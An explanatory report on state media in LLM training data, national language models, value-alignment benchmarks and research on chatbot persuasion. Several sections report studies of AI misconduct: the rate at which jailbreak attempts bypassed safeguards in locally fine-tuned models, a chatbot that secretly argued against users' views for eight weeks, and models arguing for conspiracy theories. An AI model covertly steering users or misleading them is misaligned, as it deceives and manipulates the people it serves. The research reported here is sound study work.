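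Some text is filtered out before a developer sees it. Blueprint for Free Speech notes that state outlets rarely charge readers. Many independent publishers, meanwhile, have begun to block the programs that collect web pages. Li and colleagues found that the share of English state and public media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025, and they attribute the last sharp rise to independent outlets opting out. These pages were only 0.19 percent of the English text in 2025, so the change may matter little for general questions, but it could matter more for questions about a small country that few other outlets cover.

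*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a model for European languages removed Russian state propaganda from its training data. They filtered Russian text by topic as well as by website, reasoning that Russian law suppresses other views on subjects such as gay rights, so the web gives a false picture of what Russian speakers think.

Even the final ratio does not determine the answer. If most of Developer A's 300 state articles were about the port's reopening and never mentioned the shooting, the model would learn nearly everything about who fired first from the independent articles. Instruction tuning can then change the answer.

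The mix of sources also matters when models retrieve documents. Li and colleagues let four older models retrieve documents while answering 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. Retrieving state media made the answers agree less with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 set-ups and more in only 2. Wikipedia is a debatable standard for who owns disputed land, but the experiment also found that models answered more consistently across languages when they could draw on media from all the claimants than when they retrieved only one country's media for each question.

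### The same question in Chinese and English

If state media affects commercial models through their training text, the models' answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of a study that tested this, says the researchers wrote 18 question templates, such as whether a named leader is a good leader, and filled them in to make 828 questions. Nine people who read both languages compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each answer came from. They rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3 percent of comparisons about China and 52.8 percent of those about other countries. The second figure is close to chance, so the model's answers were not simply more polite in Chinese.

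The researchers also tested 822 political questions that real users had asked a chatbot in Chinese. The Chinese answer was more favourable nearly 75 percent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and about 68 percent for GPT-4o, though language models judged these answers. All these figures measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much or which was more accurate. The models are old, but the researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the tests on models from 2026.

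In February 2026, Ko asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in both languages, including "Is Taiwan a country?", and reported that 15 of the models were inconsistent (*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026).

Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and his scoring assumes that the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, is a sovereign state. To pass, an answer must acknowledge this and must not contain certain phrases, such as "province of China" or "One China principle", even if it uses them only to explain Beijing's position. A careful account of both governments' claims could therefore fail. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max got 0 out of 10 in both languages, but it would probably come near the top if the scoring started from Beijing's premise.

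The inconsistency between languages depends less on the premise, because a model that passes a question in English and fails it in Chinese has given two different answers, whichever government is right. But the premise still determines which answers pass, and therefore which differences count.

Ko's table shows 12 inconsistent models, not 15. The other five had the same result on every question in both languages. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini always passed, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 always failed, and Llama 3.3 passed the same nine questions in each. Ko seems to have counted every model without a perfect score as inconsistent.

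Most of the 12 differed by only one or two questions. The largest gap was DeepSeek Chat's, with 5 passes in Chinese and 1 in English. Ko reports it as statistically significant, using an approximation that is unreliable for such small numbers. DeepSeek Chat's result changed on four questions, always in the same direction, and the exact probability of that happening by chance is:

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5 percent

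A gap like this would not be surprising in one model out of 17. The direction of the differences is more informative, because six of the seven American models that differed between languages did worse in Chinese, which fits what Waight and colleagues found.

Three Chinese models did worse in English. Ko suggests that their makers may have tuned them to spread Beijing's views abroad, though he calls this speculative. A simpler possibility is that his Chinese questions, which he wrote in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, led the models to draw on Taiwanese text.

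### Press freedom in 37 countries

Waight and colleagues then looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that each contain at least 70 percent of their language's speakers, so that one government's control of the press could affect most of what people publish in that language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, they asked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic about 135 political questions per country, in English and in the local language. A language model then judged which answer was more favourable to the country's leaders or institutions.

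The local-language answers were more favourable where the press was less free. Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answers were more favourable than its English ones 75 percent of the time for countries with the worst press freedom rating and 54 percent of the time for those with the best. A repeat with GPT-5.5 found the same relationship.

The researchers stress that this is a correlation. Vaguer answers in Turkmen could also explain it. English-language writing about Turkmenistan comes mostly from abroad and is often critical. If a model was trained on little Turkmen text and gives a vaguer answer in that language, the answer will look more favourable to the government than the English one, even if state media had no influence. Vagueness would make less difference for a country that the English-language press covers favourably. The results for China make the state media explanation more plausible,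 because models are trained on plenty of Chinese text and so are less likely to give vague answers in Chinese.

A repressive government does not always dominate the text in its language, and Persian is an example. In August 2026, Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* reported on 1,152 answers about Iran from seven models with web search, mostly to questions in Persian. Only 7.6 percent followed the Iranian state's account, and most of those answered questions that used the state's vocabulary. When all the models used the same search index, about a third of their citations were to media funded by foreign governments, such as BBC Persian, and less than 16 percent were to Iranian state or licensed sources.

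These results are compatible with the correlation, since a Persian answer can criticize the government and still be milder than the English one. Gazzetta also asked each question twice and found that 4 to 21 percent of the scores changed, depending on the model and the search method. Random variation of this size could explain many of the one-question gaps in Ko's benchmark.

### How far this applies to Khmer and Kazakh

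Nobody appears to have repeated the training experiment in Khmer or Kazakh. The effect may well be stronger in these languages than in Chinese, because state media supplies a far larger share of their web text.

Other differences suggest that state media may have a weaker effect in Khmer. Chinese newspapers print many of the same scripted articles, and training on these changed Llama 2's answers more than training on ordinary state news did. Cambodia's official news is probably more like ordinary state news. Khmer readers also get news from foreign broadcasters, and a model trained on little Khmer text may learn many of its facts from English text.

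A model's answers in Kazakh might lean towards the Russian government's account as well as the Kazakh government's. In the Llama 2 experiment, slant spread most easily between languages with similar writing systems, and Kazakh and Russian both use Cyrillic. Russian state outlets also have more non-English pages in FineWeb than those of any other country.

The direction of the Chinese results therefore probably carries over to both languages, but the percentages do not. A Khmer experiment would be fairly easy, because Li and colleagues collected 82,000 Cambodian pages, more than the 64,000 documents used in the largest Chinese test. Researchers would need to train a second copy of the model on other Khmer text to separate the effect of state media from the effect of the language.

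### What this means for foreign and national models

People who avoid a national model can still encounter their government's slant. A Cambodian who distrusts the ministry and asks ChatGPT in Khmer may get an answer that leans towards the official account. The slant may also be harder to recognise, since nothing about an American chatbot suggests a Cambodian official source. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers on the Chinese study, said in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger".

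Asking again in English would help people who know English, but English answers have their own biases. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on opposing national accounts of 109 historical events. In disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81 percent of the time and Russia's GigaChat-Max chose it 71 percent of the time. GigaChat-Max also chose the American account in 64 percent of disputes between the United States and the Soviet Union.

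GigaChat's answers suggest that a national model does not necessarily have a national point of view. Adding more local text may bring a model closer to that view, but where the state controls the press, the text is a poor guide to what people in the country think.

Local developers are more likely than companies in California to know which websites reprint official news, so they are better placed to remove the copies or give them less weight. Whether they do so depends on who they work for. TildeOpen's developers removed a foreign government's propaganda. A Cambodian ministry might be willing to do the same with Thai state media, but it has little reason to filter out Cambodian state media.

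## Tests of whether national models know their country and share its values

Governments that pay for a national model usually promise that it will fit their society better than a foreign one. That promise could mean any of four things, and each needs a different kind of test. The last column of the table below applies them to the chatbot that our student asked about the dock strike.

| What the model has | How to test it | In the harbour example |
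|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the country | Questions with checkable answers | It gives the date of the strike and both accounts of the shooting |
| Fluency in the language | Ratings by native speakers | It describes the strike in natural, correct sentences |
| The majority's values | Comparison with opinion surveys | It judges strikes about as most citizens do |
| The government's line | Comparison with official statements | It says that the strikers fired first |

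Developers' own benchmarks, such as AI Singapore's for SEA-LION, mostly cover knowledge and language skills. Outside researchers have also tested the models' values and compared models across countries.

### Exam questions in six languages

In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models from 2024 on 787 multiple-choice questions in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. The questions covered society, history, geography and popular culture, and most came from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams.

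The researchers use "sovereign" for any model its makers present as a national alternative, so most of their examples come from private firms. Nordic-Llama3, from Sweden's national AI research centre, is the closest to a government-backed model. The researchers did not test SEA-LION, ThaiLLM, KazLLM or the Gulf models.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each home language.

| Language | Home model | Home model's score | OpenAI GPT-4o | Meta Llama 3 (8B) |
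|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2 (72B) | 85 | 82 | 46 |
| French | Mistral (123B) | 95 | 98 | 82 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 72 | 88 | 38 |
| Korean | Exaone 3 (7.8B) | 45 | 88 | 38 |
| Thai | Typhoon (8B) | 46 | 73 | 47 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3 (8B) | 61 | 95 | 62 |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o on the exam for its own country. But GPT-4o is probably far larger than the 8-billion-parameter models, so Llama 3 is a fairer comparison for Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3, which were built from it. Typhoon answered three fewer of the 227 Thai questions correctly than Llama 3 did, and Nordic-Llama3 one fewer of the 101 Norwegian ones. The extra training added no knowledge that these exams could detect. It may have kept Nordic-Llama3 from getting worse in Norwegian, though, because the model scored between 9 and 25 points below Llama 3 in the other five languages.

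The best evidence for national models comes from Korea. HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, scored about 15 points higher in Korean than the large Mistral and Qwen models, although it did no better than Qwen in any other language. Exaone 3.5, a later Korean model with 32 billion parameters, scored 75 percent, slightly higher than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

The ten models averaged 77 percent in their home languages and 65 percent in the others. If models had no real advantage in their home language, a gap at least this large would still occur about 11 percent of the time. The exams also differed in difficulty. The ten models averaged 93 percent on the English questions and 48 percent on the Thai ones, so an American model scores well in its home language partly because the English exam was easy.

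### Better Thai without more knowledge of Thailand

Chae and colleagues also asked 15 native speakers, two or three per country, to rate the models' answers from 1 to 5. There were five questions for each country, on topics such as greetings, taboos and food. Typhoon scored 3.0 for fluency in Thai and Llama 3 scored 1.0, although their scores on the Thai exam were almost equal. Further training had apparently improved Typhoon's written Thai but not its knowledge of Thailand.

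Fluency can also hide mistakes. Both Korean models wrote good Korean but wrongly advised a wedding guest to wear traditional dress. A foreigner who reads Korean would have little reason to doubt such an answer.

With so few raters, small differences in these scores mean little, but some differences were large. For cultural fit in Norwegian, GPT-4o scored 5.0 and Nordic-Llama3 scored 1.8.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separated knowledge from fluency on a larger scale, with about 80 models and 13 languages. They used general questions that require no local knowledge, and questions about local matters that native speakers had selected from regional exams and benchmarks. They asked both kinds in English and in the local language. On general questions, the difference between the two languages shows how much weaker the model is in the local language. Subtracting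 it leaves the part that concerns local knowledge:

local advantage = (local-language ability − English ability, on local questions) − (local-language ability − English ability, on general questions)

Ability here is on a logarithmic scale of odds. For Telugu and Nepali, which have the least digital text of the 13, the average result was:

−0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95

For example, a model that gets 70 percent of both kinds of question right in English would get about 41 percent of the general questions right in Telugu, but 64 percent of the local ones. The drop is much smaller for local questions, presumably because the model learned many of those facts from Telugu text.

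The local advantage was positive in 98 percent of the combinations of model and language, and it was larger for models from the region. In Chinese it averaged 1.44 for Chinese models and 0.74 for the rest, and in Arabic it averaged 1.25 for two Emirati models and 0.65 for the rest. This supports the case for countries building their own models, although models may also do better in the local language because they saw some of the exam questions during training.

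The results were less favourable for models adapted from another developer's model, as most government-backed models are. Zhang and colleagues tested five such models, all of which were more fluent in their own language than general models were. The local advantage was larger than usual in the two Greek models and the Polish one, but slightly smaller in the Persian and Arabic ones. *MSQA* (2026), which tests factual knowledge across cultures, recommends training on text that local people wrote rather than on translations, but half of ALLaM's Arabic training text was machine-translated.

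A model can also score well on knowledge of a country but perform poorly in its language. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that several older models scored higher on knowledge of China, India and Japan than of Germany or Spain, even though they performed poorly in Chinese and Hindi.

### Safety after local training

Local training can weaken a model's safeguards. Chae and colleagues tried 750 times to bypass each model's safeguards and get harmful answers. They succeeded in 16 percent of attempts with Llama 3, 34 percent with Typhoon and 71 percent with Nordic-Llama3. When they made ten harmful requests directly, Llama 3 complied with none, Typhoon with one and Nordic-Llama3 with five.

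Large commercial models also did badly. The rate was 57 percent for Mistral's largest model and 62 percent for Qwen's, so the problem is not limited to small national projects. But Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 both did worse than the model they were adapted from, which suggests that further training weakened its safeguards. A ministry that adapts a foreign model therefore needs to test its safety again.

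### Chinese models that answer like Americans

Questions about values have no correct answers, so researchers usually give models a survey that people have already taken. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. The first was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate how well 36 statements about matters such as care, loyalty and purity describe them. The second was a set of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. The researchers gave each model each survey 20 times under each set of conditions. About 500 people from each country had answered the first survey, and more than 2,300 from each had answered the second.

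To measure closeness, the researchers first standardised the ratings. From each rating they subtracted the respondent's own average, then divided by the spread of that respondent's ratings. They then compared every model with every person by cosine similarity, which for standardised ratings works out as:

closeness = average over all questions of (model's standardised rating × person's standardised rating)

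The result runs from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones. Here is an invented example with three questions, each answered on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

| Respondent | Divorce | Hitting a child | Claiming benefits unfairly | Closeness to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 | 2 | 2 | |
| Person A | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Person B | 3 | 6 | 3 | −0.50 |
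| Person C | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

Person C is much less accepting of divorce than the model, but the two match perfectly on this measure because each rates divorce as more acceptable than two other acts and rates those two as equally bad. The measure therefore captures people's priorities but not how strict they are overall.

All the models' answers were closer to those of American respondents than to those of Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey questions, the gap in closeness was 0.30, and it was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. The gap appeared even though the researchers compared Chinese respondents with the models' answers in Chinese. Telling a model that it was Chinese also changed little. On average, giving a model the same nationality as the respondents raised closeness by about 0.04.

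Much of the gap comes from a few subjects. On the moral questionnaire, the gap shrank by about a third when Haslett and colleagues left out the statements about care, which the models and the Americans rated much higher than the Chinese respondents did. On the other survey, the models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming benefits unfairly. Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than American ones.

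The likely causes include English training text, training on the output of American models, and tuning that rewards harmless answers, since avoiding harm is close to what the questionnaire calls "care". The companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers could not test these explanations.

Two details weaken the result somewhat. Five models, two of them Chinese, refused to answer at least one World Values Survey question every time it was asked, so the main comparison on that survey covers only 15 models. On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. The Chinese respondents probably differed more among themselves, which would make it harder for any model to match them. That variation cannot explain the whole gap, because every model leaned further towards the Americans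 than the Chinese average did.

### How stable the measured values are

People's answers to a survey depend somewhat on how the questions are asked. A model's answers can depend on this so much that they show little about its values.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Russian universities and business schools, tested 20 models on 224 short scenarios. Each scenario offers two acceptable choices. On one scale the choice is between a religious and a secular option, and on the other it is between obedience and personal freedom. The researchers varied the model's role and the subject. For 11 models they also varied the language (English or Russian) and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

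The scores varied considerably with the model's task and the topic. Models chose the secular or freer option 80 percent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57 percent when acting on a user's behalf. They chose it 76 percent of the time in scenarios about family and 55 percent in those about science. Switching to Russian changed scores by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

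The order of the models was steadier. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 when the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random ones. Across the four roles, it was 0.74 on the scale of obedience and freedom and 0.51 on the religious scale. The rankings were most stable at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, while the Russian model T-lite ranged from 4th to 19th on the scale of obedience and freedom. Country of origin did not determine the order, since Claude and GPT-5 are both American and GPT-5 stayed in the bottom quarter on that scale.

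*GYROval* used a single prompt template, so it did not test whether models express the same values when the prompt is reworded. Its developers also kept the two options in a fixed order. In 129 of the 141 scenarios that they could classify, the secular or freer option came second, so a model that tended to choose the second option would have looked more liberal. They found no such tendency in a pilot test but did not record the test's details.

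Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, did test rewording, though only of the instructions that precede a question. They gave 12 models ten survey questions with 30 versions of the instructions, in neutral, friendly and combative tones, and calculated a ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

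If a model's answers vary by 0.4 points between repeats and 0.8 between wordings, while the models differ from each other by 1.0, the ratio of noise to difference between models is 1.2. The noise is then larger than the differences the researchers want to measure. In the actual results, the ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42 percent). A change of tone moved one model as far on a map of cultural values as some countries are from each other. Even so, under neutral instructions, every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell in the half that stresses self-expression, which fits earlier findings of a Western lean.

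Models' answers also depend on the answer format. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

The main result from Haslett and colleagues is probably sound, because the American lean is large and a similar one appears in tests with other models and questions. The 0.03 difference between Chinese and American models is too small to trust, because the researchers used only one wording. The main result also may not extend to values in general. Several of the 19 survey questions concern sex and family, and *GYROval* shows that scores depend heavily on the subject. Khan and colleagues also found that agreement with a culture on some issues poorly predicted agreement on others.

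The exam results from Chae and colleagues depend less on wording, since the questions have correct answers. Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 each differed from Llama 3 by one to three questions, and a change in format could easily reverse differences that small. It probably wouldn't reverse GPT-4o's lead of 61 questions over Typhoon. The ratings of cultural fit are less reliable than either.

### Why the government's line needs a separate test

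Haslett and colleagues conclude that American values persist in Chinese models despite Beijing's order to uphold core socialist values. But the 19 World Values Survey questions they chose are about personal and social conduct, so they cannot test political obedience. The survey has no Chinese answers to some of its questions about political systems and security. A Chinese model can answer questions about divorce as an American would and still refuse to discuss a banned protest, as DeepSeek often does. China's rules give companies much stronger reasons to control a model's political answers than to adjust its view of divorce.

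The official values also differ from what Chinese people believe. *C-VARC* (2025) describes a collection of value rules for tuning Chinese models, based on 50 narrower values derived from the twelve core socialist values. A model tuned on these rules might follow the official list closely, but only a survey could show whether its answers match public opinion.

Separating knowledge from the government's position is harder. Citizenship and civil service exams are convenient tests because they have official answers, but the state decides those answers. In our hypothetical country, the only accepted answer to a school exam question about who fired first might be "the strikers". A model that mentioned the survivors' account would lose a mark and appear to know less about its country. The Thai and Kazakh tests that penalise comments on the monarchy or departures from the official position have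 the same flaw. Researchers could avoid it by scoring disputed questions separately and accepting answers that give both accounts.

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another because each depends most on a different stage of its development. Its knowledge depends largely on its size and training data, its fluency on the amount of training text in the language, and its values partly on the examples used to tune it. A government can train a model to follow its official positions late in development without making it better informed or more fluent.

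### Whom a national average leaves out

Even a model that matches its country's average may match few of the people in it. Suppose 60 percent of a country's people rate divorce at 1 out of 10 and the other 40 percent rate it at 9. The average is:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2

A model's answer of 4 would be very close to the average even though nobody gave that answer, while an answer of 1 would match the majority but not the other two people in five.

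Averages can mislead about models too. In an earlier study by Didenko and colleagues, Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT chose individualist answers in some situations and collectivist ones in others, so an average would have made both look moderate.

One remedy is to compare the whole range of answers. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) does this for 13 countries, none of them in Southeast or Central Asia. But a national sample still gives small groups little weight. Most Thais are Buddhist, so a model that reproduced Thai opinion perfectly could be a poor guide to the views of the Malay-speaking Muslims in the far south.

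It is also debatable whether a model should share the majority's values. To bring Chinese models closer to Chinese survey answers, developers would have to make them less accepting of homosexuality and more accepting of corporal punishment. Some users would find such models more familiar, but they would probably serve a gay teenager in China worse than current ones do.

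## What is known about public reliance on chatbots for information

The effect of a slanted model depends on how people use it. Researchers have surveyed how many people get news from chatbots and run experiments on how much chatbots can change people's minds. The surveys mostly concern commercial services such as ChatGPT, and most of the experiments used British or American participants or issues. The results may not carry over to a Khmer or Kazakh chatbot run by a ministry.

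### How many people get news from chatbots

About 10 percent of people use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 percent in 2025, according to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), an international survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from southern and eastern Europe. The share in India was 22 percent in 2026, according to Newsreel Asia's *AI is Changing How Indian Newsrooms Reach Audiences*, and 18 percent a year earlier, according to ThePrint's *Indians biggest consumers of AI-generated news & most comfortable with it*. India is an imperfect guide to Cambodia, though, because many Indians can use a chatbot in English.

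Only 1 percent of people in the Reuters Institute's survey called AI their main source of news. Average reliance on chatbots for news therefore can't exceed 1 percent, and it is probably lower, since some of those people presumably check the answers.

The survey asked about news, however, and much of what people ask a chatbot is not news. The student asking about the dock strike would not count. American figures suggest that the wider habit is more common. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and about 42 percent of those users searched for information with them:

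0.5 × 0.42 = 21 percent of adults

Pew's figure does not show how many of these people used anything else as well.

Seventeen percent of young people use chatbots for news, compared with 5 percent of the oldest group. Among the keenest news readers the figure is 18 percent, and among those who look at the news once a day it is 7 percent. Keen readers have other sources to check an answer against, so the typical user is fairly well protected from errors for now. That could change if chatbots spread to people who read little news.

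People's reasons for using chatbots for news suggest why they might use a national model. A third of these users do so to translate news into the language they prefer. About a quarter say chatbots are the first place they go for most things.

A third of chatbot users also ask whether a news source is reliable, and this use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is poor. An independent chatbot could be a useful check for someone who doubts the local newspapers, but one run by the government that controls those newspapers would be a bad check, and the user might not realise it.

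### Trust and checking

The Reuters Institute found that 20 percent of the public trust news from AI chatbots, while 37 percent trust most news most of the time. Among people who use chatbots for news, 44 percent trust the news chatbots provide, compared with 17 percent of non-users. Countries with more trust in chatbots also use them more, and this link is stronger for chatbots than for social media. People may use chatbots because they trust them, or come to trust them through use, and a single survey cannot separate the two.

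The survey also asked how often people open the original news source behind an answer. Across 27 countries, 4 percent of all respondents said they always or often did so from a chatbot, and 9 percent used chatbots for news at all. The share among users is therefore:

4 ÷ 9 = 44 percent

More than half of users, then, rarely or only sometimes look at the source. Users reported these habits themselves and may overstate how often they check. But chatbot users who click through are more likely than users of search engines or social media to do so to verify the news or learn about the source, which suggests that some of them are sceptical.

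Opening a chatbot's sources also gives users limited protection. If a government chatbot retrieves only official documents, a student could open all three links under an answer and find the official inquiry's account in each.

Trust in the government also matters for a government-backed chatbot, and that trust is far from certain in Cambodia and Iran. If trust drives the use of state chatbots, as it seems to for commercial ones, their most frequent users will be people who already trust the government. These users' views have less room to shift because they are already closer to the official account, but these users are also less likely to question that account.

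### Who uses the government-backed chatbots

The surveys do not separate government-backed chatbots from ChatGPT or Gemini, and some seemingly relevant official figures count other things. Thailand's 1.3 million sign-ups, for example, were for TH-AI Passport, which mainly offers foreign models. Download counts would not show how many people use a model either, because one downloaded copy might serve a single researcher or all of a hospital's patients.

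If few people use a state chatbot, even a strong slant does little harm for now. Concern about it then rests on a prediction that more people will start using it, perhaps because they lack a good alternative in their language, because schools and public offices adopt it, or because an internet shutdown leaves nothing else. Low use limits the benefits just as much, since even a good Khmer model does not help Khmer speakers if they don't use it.

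Even if few people use a state's own chatbot, more could be using the model behind it. A survey would probably miss people who use a model such as SEA-LION through another organisation's service.

### How far one conversation can move people

Today's chatbots are more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with a model about something non-political.

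The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and the debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The table shows how far each group moved opinion relative to the comparison group.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
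| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI model ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to human persuaders.

The models' persuasive advantage over coached debaters seems to come from the amount of information they give. A model's average reply had 294 words and arrived within a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the debaters.

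The total number of claims a persuader made predicted their success better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false (a correlation of 0.05). This is one of the more worrying results for a government-backed model, because it suggests that users would not notice if the model defended the official account of the strike with invented details.

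In the fourth experiment, the effect extended to what people did with small amounts of their own money. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI model gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

But most of these effects fade. Five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports an earlier experiment, found that between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after one month. A single conversation therefore still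 has a small effect after most of a year, and frequent conversations might have a larger one.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also compared conversations with fixed messages written by the same models. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive for GPT-4o and 52 percent more for GPT-4.5. A state that moved its message from a leaflet to a chatbot could expect some gain in persuasion, as long as people were willing to discuss the subject with the chatbot.

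That condition is hard to meet outside these experiments, which paid participants to spend a quarter of an hour on a political topic. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that turning this ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to the technology. The lack of visible cases is only moderate evidence against such influence, since covert influence would be hard to see, but large effects on elections or public opinion would probably have left some sign.

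### Eight weeks of covert argument

In November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which reports an experiment on something much closer to what people fear from government-backed models. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against each participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

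Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions are spread), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If opinions followed a bell curve, the covert argument would move a person from the middle to about the 51st percentile, and the open conversation would move them to the 64th. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

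The covert effect is small enough that it could be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance alone would typically produce a gap between two of them of about:

√(1/1,050 + 1/1,050) = 0.04 standard deviations

Adjusting for participants' earlier opinions would reduce this somewhat. The true effect could be a few times larger than the estimate but would still be far smaller than that of the open conversation.

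This is good evidence against one version of the fear, in which a chatbot leans slightly in every answer and slowly carries a country with it. The chatbot in the experiment had a hidden aim, knew which way to push each person, and had two months to do it. If a tenth of adults used such a chatbot, the shift in the whole country's opinion would be:

0.1 × 1 point = 0.1 points

Even if every adult used it, the shift would be only 1 point.

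Results from Hackenburg and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. An open conversation stays on one subject and can deliver dozens of claims about it, while a covert chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up, which may seldom happen when people mostly want help with emails and homework. A government could tell its chatbot to argue openly, but Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation, and users who find it tiresome can close it.

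The experiment leaves several parts of the worry untested. Participants already had an opinion about the policy, which the chatbot had to overcome. Our student has no opinion about who fired first, so one confident sentence from a chatbot might settle the question for good.

Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that process by deceiving them. A chatbot that leaves out the survivors' testimony gives the student no argument to reject. An opinion survey might miss the effect, since it would show up as a gap in the student's knowledge. The right way to measure it would be to test students' knowledge after months of use.

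Eight weeks is also short compared with a school career. If the effect grew steadily, it would reach about 6.5 points after a year, which is 6.5 times as long. If each small change faded as quickly as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the total would level off well below that. The experiment cannot show which would happen.

Participants could presumably also learn about the policy elsewhere, and other sources can undo a chatbot's influence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. It could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, though arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes. Later corrections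 reversed the effect of the misleading conversations.

That last result is reassuring for a country with several sources of information, but where the state's chatbot is the only convenient source, people may never receive a correction. Misled participants might not have looked for one, because they rated the model as more informative than other participants did and reported more trust in AI afterwards. Costello and colleagues also found that instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories. The people who write a national chatbot's instructions could therefore do much to prevent or cause such harm.

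### Errors that nobody intended

Chatbots also mislead people when no political motive is involved. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven services with questions that people commonly type into Google. In October, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote stated a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9 percent could have caused someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

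In the test reported in *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the testers said that a comparison with the web version gave similar results. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) had reported a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. That study used a broader standard because it counted incomplete answers, so the difference in results does not show that the chatbots improved.

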